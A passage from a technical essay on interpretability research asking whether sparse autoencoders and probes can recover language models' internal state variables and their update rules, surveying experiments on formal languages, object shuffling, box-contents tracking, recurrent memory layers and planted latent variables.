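It is doubtful that even this group represents a belief state. The second language model could rarely recognise the second-person corner in unmodified text. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, position was a worse predictor than the best single latent for 84% of the tokens. The results fit a distinction between first and third person at least as well as a belief about three states. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says confirming it would require text in which the correct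 belief is known.

### Latents that match a variable but don't control it

The correct variables are easier to identify in a formal language. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) tests SAEs on small transformers trained on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple English grammar. More than 99% of the strings each model generated were valid. The SAEs contained latents for several variables a programmer would expect. One was active when the bracket depth exceeded a threshold, another when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part, and others on particular parts of speech.

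Changing these latents had no visible effect in tests. The researchers set the latent for "exactly one more part" to its highest value, to zero and to its negative extreme, using expressions that needed one, two, four or eight more parts. The model supplied the right number of parts every time. In the English model, changing the latent for adjectives didn't change the mix of parts of speech in the output either.

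The model could still use a counter, because other latents may have carried the same information. Setting one latent to "one more part" leaves any record of "four more parts" in the others. The result means that a latent can closely track a variable of the automaton without being the model's only copy of it, or even a copy the model uses. In Othello, by contrast, changing the directions the probes had found altered the predicted moves.

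The SAEs were also sensitive to details of their training. With one sparsity rule, arithmetic models running on the SAE's reconstructions produced valid output from 0% to 99.9% of the time, depending on how the researchers scaled the vectors. For brackets, the best average was about 50%, which means many reconstructions had lost information the model needed. Menon and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards latents for having causal effects, and the resulting latents often changed the output in understandable ways.

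In larger models, many latents affect the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to predict which tokens each latent should make more likely. For about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models, the predicted tokens formed a coherent set, though this share depends on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing such a latent changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparable latent did in 88–100% of cases. But like the apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues found, such a latent may carry no information forward to later tokens. Some of the remaining latents may affect later tokens by changing attention patterns, which makes them interesting candidates for state variables even if no word describes them.

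### Whether one dictionary can be enough

The results so far could arise because the model has a definite list of features and SAEs recover it imperfectly. Under the strong feature hypothesis, such a list exists and completely describes the network's computation, and each feature is a direction with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but this doesn't establish the strong hypothesis.

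One objection is that concepts have no natural smallest size. "Dog" could be one feature or a separate feature for each breed. A large enough dictionary could even have a latent for every text in the data, which would again describe the model as one automaton, with a state for each text. The definition of a state gives a reason to stop splitting, because the model's state doesn't need to distinguish two breeds if they lead to the same predictions after every continuation.

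Another objection is that a system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move after searching thousands of positions, with no internal variable for the reason. Similarly, a network's knowledge of how a knight moves could lie in the mechanism that computes moves. This is a serious problem for attempts to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one. It matters less for a factored description of the state, which already puts such knowledge in the update rules, though those rules still have to be simple enough to write down.

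Some variables also make sense only within a particular computation. For example, a counter of how many times a procedure has repeated a step may not correspond to anything in the text. People would struggle to name it from the inputs that activate it, but it could be an excellent state variable, with few values and a simple update rule.

The case is harder when different parts of a network read the same activations in different ways. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Mechanisms that look up facts about bears would read the "bear" direction, while those that work out whether something fits through a door would read the "size" direction. The model would then be using both animals and attributes as variables.

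A version with two attributes shows why no dictionary can give the right values for both. Let the directions for size, s, and furriness, f, be at right angles, and let

bear = 0.6s + 0.8f

When the text mentions a bear, the mechanism for facts about bears reads a value of 1, and the mechanisms for size and furriness read 0.6 and 0.8. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to rebuild the activation as a sum, so it can use either "bear" at 1 or size at 0.6 plus furriness at 0.8. Using all three would give a vector twice as long as the real one. The sparsity penalty favours "bear" alone because its total strength is 1 instead of 1.4. A description of the size mechanism then needs a connection from every animal's variable.

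One reply is that the attributes are the real variables and "bear" is just a name for a common combination of them. This makes the mechanism for size simple, but each fact about bears then depends on up to 50 attributes. Another reply is that a real model would need a separate label for each animal so that it could represent a tiny or pink bear. Adding labels doesn't remove the difficulty if some mechanisms still read overlapping directions.

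The conflict is less severe for a description of the model's state, because state variables don't have to add up to the activation vector. The description can include both "animal" and "size" and give a rule for working out one from the other. The two variables won't be independent, and an experimenter who changes the animal but not its size will produce an unusual activation, but the description can still be short. In the example, all the variables and their values can't be read from a single dictionary. Nobody has measured how often real models work like the example.

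Some evidence suggests that SAEs miss variables that models use. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained directly on activations. If latents were the model's true variables, probes trained on them should have learned from fewer examples or worked better on new data, but Engels did not find this advantage. Engels also found that SAEs of different sizes tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly, and suggested that SAEs miss features that are active most of the time.

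Such features matter for this argument because the language and the current subject's number always have a value in the text tracker. A method that relies on most features being inactive could miss these variables or scatter them over many latents for narrower combinations.

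## Whether the variables have update rules of their own

Even a complete list of variables describes a language model's state at only one moment. The argument's fifth premise adds an update rule for each variable, but a transformer has no built-in transition function that we could read these rules from.

### Where a transformer keeps its state

When a transformer reads a token, it computes a new column of activations, with one residual stream vector for each layer, and leaves the earlier columns as they were. Attention looks up information in those columns through stored vectors called keys and values. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the text, and its entries never change. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, contrast this design with a system that updates its state directly:

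sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A transformer's state in Myhill and Nerode's sense is whatever in the cache affects later predictions, and it can be spread over every position and layer. The text tracker's quotation variable, for example, need not be stored anywhere as a bit, because the model can compute at each new position whether a quotation is open by attending to the earlier quotation marks.

Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It answered "lower" to a guess of 60 and "higher" to a later guess of 70, but no number is both below 60 and above 70. The model had not written a number down, so it computed each reply afresh from the conversation.

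A transformer could update a variable step by step, but only a limited number of times. A layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so each new value would have to be computed at least one layer above the last, and a 12-layer network would run out of layers after about 12 updates. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues constructed avoid this limit by combining many tokens at once.

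The same restriction means that one position can contain different values of the same variable in different layers. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Earlier work on Gemma-2-9B found that such a word stays ambiguous in the lower layers and is resolved, here to a river bank, only in the higher layers. The lower layers at later tokens can't use that conclusion, so a question about a cash machine can bring back the financial meaning. A model can make a conclusion available to its lower layers by writing it out as text, as reasoning models do. Otherwise, an update rule has to specify the layer as well as the variable.

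### Predicting a value and producing it

A rule can predict a variable's next value without describing how the network produces it. Suppose a probe finds the quotation variable in the output of a transformer's last layer. The rule "flip at every quotation mark" might predict its values perfectly. But later positions don't receive the last layer's output, so changing the variable there could affect its next value only by changing the token the model generates.

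A predictive rule is enough to describe a model's behaviour on the texts where it holds. The causal path matters for predicting what an intervention will do, or whether the rule will still hold on unusual texts. For example, the parity networks of Liu and colleagues matched a two-state rule until sequences were longer than those in training.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, traced both the rule and the path in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on Mess3, the three-state process that also appeared in the five-factor experiment. Attention can't compute each new belief from the previous one, as the ideal update does, so it adds a separate correction for each earlier token:

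belief after attention = π + the sum of (belief given token s alone − π) over all tokens s so far

Here π is the belief before any token, and every term refers to the current hidden state, so older tokens matter less. In one version of the process, a token's weight fell to 55% of its previous value with each position further back. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this pattern from the process's transition probabilities, and the trained attention weights closely matched it. The feed-forward part then turned the sum into something close to the ideal belief. The step-by-step rule therefore predicts the network's final activations well, even though the network never computes each belief from the previous one. This is an unusually complete explanation of an update, but it covers only a single variable with three hidden states.

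For larger models, some researchers have fitted simple predictive rules to SAE latents. An ordinary SAE processes each token separately, which *Priors in Time* (2025) interprets as an assumption that latents are independent across time. Its alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give every feature a memory with its own rate of decay:

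hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The SAE computes aₜ from the activation at token t, and hₜ is the feature's running value. This value decays by half in one token if λ is 0.5 and in about 69 tokens if λ is 0.99. Luo and colleagues trained such SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Most features decayed quickly, and the few that decayed slowly carried information about subject matter. In texts that joined exam questions from different subjects, a probe on the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

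The language model still does most of the updating, even though the formula resembles a list of 16,384 separate update rules with one parameter each. The SAE computes aₜ from an activation that already reflects the whole context, so the formula needs more than a feature's old value and the next token to give its next value. A fading average of past tokens is also much better suited to tracking a topic than to tracking a bit that flips at every quotation mark. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has no interactions between features, although features for the same topic tended to stay active together.

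Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used GPT-2 small's weights to derive rules for features in the outputs of its attention heads. The simplest rules activate a feature when one property occurred earlier in the text and another is present at the current token, such as "if" earlier and "then" now. About 100 of these rules described most features well, though less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all.

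The rules for some features also needed exceptions or counts. One feature responded to the ends of web addresses, but less if "twitter" had appeared earlier. Another grew stronger as the word "games" was repeated. When Friedman and colleagues put words that should suppress a feature at the start of a text, the feature's activation fell as predicted.

These rules describe part of how the model computes the feature from text, and none of them uses the feature's previous value. At 100 rules per feature, 10,000 features would need a million rules, many of which would refer to features in lower layers that need rules of their own.

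### Tracking shuffled objects

Shuffling a row of objects is a good test of state tracking because the correct update is known exactly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 shuffles, using three or five objects. The model had to give the current order after each shuffle. There are 6 possible orders for three objects and 120 for five.

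Li and colleagues used probes and copied activations between runs to see which of four procedures the models had learned. They found no sign of step-by-step updating. Some models seemed to use the logarithmic-depth shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described, so their lower layers represented the net effect of a recent stretch of shuffles rather than the current order.

Other models computed the parity of the order separately. An order is even if it takes an even number of swaps to reach, and odd otherwise. Some early attention heads attended to the odd shuffles, and a probe could read the parity several layers before it could read the full order. The models computed the rest of the order by combining shuffles in larger and larger groups.

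With three objects, these models stored parity at right angles to a second variable with three values, so the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism. Parity is a proper state variable because its next value depends only on its current value and the next shuffle. (It is also a natural first machine for a Krohn–Rhodes cascade.) The second variable might not have such a rule. Each of its values covers one even order and one odd order, and there are two ways to form such pairs:

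- The two orders have the same object A, say, in the same place. The variable then records where A is and has its own rule, because a shuffle always moves the object in a given place to the same new place.
- The two orders have the same object in the first place, say. The variable then records which object is there, and its rule needs the rest of the order, because a shuffle can bring in an object from another place.

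Li and colleagues found that this second variable differed between training runs, and that the models seemed to compute it in a brittle way. So there is good evidence that parity has a clean update rule, but not that the second variable does.

For five objects, an obvious factored description has one variable for each object's location. It needs 25 values instead of 120 states, and every variable has its own update rule. Li and colleagues probed for the complete order and its parity, so their results don't show whether any model used this description.

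The models also show that networks can behave alike but use different variables. Changing only the order of the training data could change which procedure a model learned. Models with and without separate parity both solved the task up to about the length of the training sequences, but in those without it, a linear probe could read parity only in the last layer or not at all. On longer sequences, the models with separate parity still got parity right after they began to get the order wrong, which is further evidence that they computed the two parts separately.

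### Updating facts stated in ordinary language

Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments did not show how a model would update its answer if Alice moved to Spain. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied changes of this kind in models trained on ordinary text and code. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

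At the last token, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance is about 0.5) whether an object was in the box the question named. Probes for the location of any object mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). Tang and colleagues also found no evidence that the model updated the boxes' contents as it read each operation, or that it worked through the operations layer by layer at the end. It seemed to collect the relevant statements in parallel once the question had named a box. The information about the other boxes was still available in the cache, but the model hadn't organised it into seven variables.

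The shuffling models, by contrast, combined operations across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models didn't need to because the texts name the objects, so a model can look the names up.

The mechanism for removing objects was less reliable, because the model attached a tag that suppressed the removed object's name for every box, not only the one it had left. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of error, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. In the story, the contents of Box 1 depend only on operations that involve Box 1, but a rule that predicts the model's answer about Box 1 may also have to mention removals from other boxes. The model adds this coupling itself, whereas the coupling between squares in Othello comes from the rules of the game.

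### Language models that carry a state forward

Some newer language models have recurrent layers, which do carry a state from token to token. One design, Gated DeltaNet, stores it in a matrix S and updates it as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The matrix works as a memory that stores each vector v under a key k. At each token, the layer scales down the whole memory by a factor αₜ, partly erases what it had stored under the new key, and writes the new vector there. The number βₜ sets how strongly the layer erases and writes.

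Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained an SAE on these matrices. Each dictionary entry has the same form as a single write, so it can replace one. In tests on three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young replaced a write with the dictionary entry that the SAE had activated most strongly, then let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. But the median change was still about 70% as large as after deletion in two of the layers, and 37% as large in the third.

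The equation also determines what happens to an entry after the layer writes it. Each later token multiplies it by α and removes the part that overlaps with the new key. For eight dictionary entries, a formula based on the product of the α's predicted an entry's effect on token scores with a median R² of 0.98. For edits that Young chose to promote particular tokens, the formula got the direction right 85% of the time but predicted the size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16.

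Because the update is linear in S, two entries in the same memory fade without affecting each other, as long as the keys and the values of α and β stay the same. This is closer to separate update rules than anything known in a large transformer, but the equation gives only part of each rule. Other parts of the network compute α, β, k and v from the context, so we would also need rules for what the model writes and when. α also applies to the whole memory, so a topic and a bracket stored there would fade at the same rate unless new keys erased one of them sooner.

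The dictionary is also unstable. When Young retrained it with a different seed, fewer than 1% of its entries had close matches. In a layer of a larger Qwen model, replacing a write was better than deleting it only 48% of the time. Recurrence also doesn't guarantee good state tracking, since Mozer and colleagues note that its most popular form can't track state in general.

### Loops that run through the written text

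When a model writes, each token it emits becomes part of its next input, so its features can also influence later ones this way. Bricken and colleagues found that some groups of latents in their one-layer model resembled small automata. The simplest was a single latent for base64 text, which promoted tokens such as "Qg" that activated it again at the next step.

Another group, with two latents, produced names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One was active on words in capitals and promoted an underscore, and the other was active on underscores and promoted more capitals. A group of four produced simple HTML, with opening tags, line breaks and indentation.

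The latents in these groups affect one another only through the emitted tokens, because the model has one layer and no other position receives the output of its feed-forward part. Bricken and colleagues point out that the latents hadn't learned to work together, since the model only learned to predict text in which these patterns occur. They suggest that reinforcement learning could produce features that adapt to one another through the text. If someone replaced the underscore with a full stop, the earlier latent would have no further influence, so the model doesn't carry its value forward as a state.

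The diagrams of these groups are also less complete than they look. For instance, the HTML diagram leaves out what happens after the model writes "href". Bricken and colleagues drew it from a dictionary of only 512 latents, and in larger dictionaries the latents split and the diagrams become more complex. Usually only one group is active at a time, since a text usually isn't in both base64 and HTML. The groups are better understood as regions of one large automaton than as the separate variables of a factored one.

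### Forcing a network to use discrete states

Another approach is to change the network so that it has discrete states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the outputs of a transformer's attention heads and feed-forward parts with sums of k vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. They then trained the network further with this restriction. One of their tests used an automaton with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten randomly chosen states. Each state appeared in the text as a two-digit number, with one token per digit.

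With k = 1, the network learned codes for individual states. These codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward codes with those of another state, the predicted next step shifted almost entirely to one that would follow that state. This is strong evidence that a discrete value inside the network can control a transition.

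Restricting the network to one code at a time lowered the share of generated transitions that were valid from 96.8% to 63.7%. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised it to 95.8%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to read as a state. In a language model with 410 million parameters, a milder restriction on the attention heads lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an unrestricted model with 160 million parameters.

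The experiment also doesn't test whether a network can update several variables separately. The network had a code for each of 100 states, and that describes it as a single automaton. It also had codes for particular digits after particular states, and there were 686 such combinations. The automaton's transitions were random, so it probably had no smaller variables to find. Its state could also be determined from the last two tokens, so the network didn't have to store anything for long.

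### Recovering transitions from activations

If a network has discrete states, we should be able to estimate from its activations how likely each state is to follow another. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with two-layer transformers trained on hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six tokens. The method sorts activations into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and counts the transitions between clusters. The table below gives the average divergence between the estimated and true transition probabilities, where 0 would be a perfect match.

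| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled cluster labels | SAE on trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.416 |

In the easy case, the trained network gives good estimates, but the untrained network's are almost as good. Its activations also depend on the tokens it has read, and in the easy case those tokens reveal a lot about the hidden state. Only the medium case shows a clear benefit from training. The SAE did not improve the estimates in any of the three cases.

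In the hard case, the method did no better than with shuffled labels, although the trained networks predicted tokens almost as well as an ideal predictor. Replacing an activation with the average for a chosen state moved the predictions towards that state in the easy and medium cases, but in the hard case the average for a wrong state worked nearly as well. The likely reason for both results is that a good predictor must spread probability over several states when the tokens are ambiguous, and these mixtures don't fall into four groups.

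A discrete variable may suit brackets better than a speaker's intentions, because the text marks brackets clearly. Even in the easy case, the method recovers only how often one state follows another, while an update rule for a language model would also have to include the token that caused the change. The experiment covers one small hidden variable, and X contains no claims about natural language.

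*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought this kind of test closer to natural language by hiding a variable with a known rule in ordinary text. As Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at each token. The rule placed the directions on a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

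A linear probe partly recovered the ideal belief about the hidden direction from the new model, with an R² of 0.49. Much of this came from the model recognising the eight styles of text. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 is the evidence that the new model had learned the ring's transitions. This difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the text before the first change in each document, where knowing the transitions doesn't help.

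The arrangement of the eight states inside the model gives further evidence. Neighbouring states could have similar average activations just because the model retains information about the previous state, so Jerpelea again used only text from before the first change. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true one fitted the model's activations best. In the control models, it ranked near the middle. The probability of it coming first by chance is 1 in 2,520, or at most about 0.5% if Jerpelea had picked the best of the model's 12 layers. But the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the states' average activations, and Jerpelea did not intervene on the model to test whether it uses the ring.

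The planted variable shared the network with everything else the model needed to predict text, so a model can learn something about one variable's transitions without seeing that variable in isolation. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model updates the planted variable separately from the language's own variables, whose transition rules nobody knows. Planting several variables with known rules, some independent and some coupled, would test this directly, and Jerpelea suggests this as future work.
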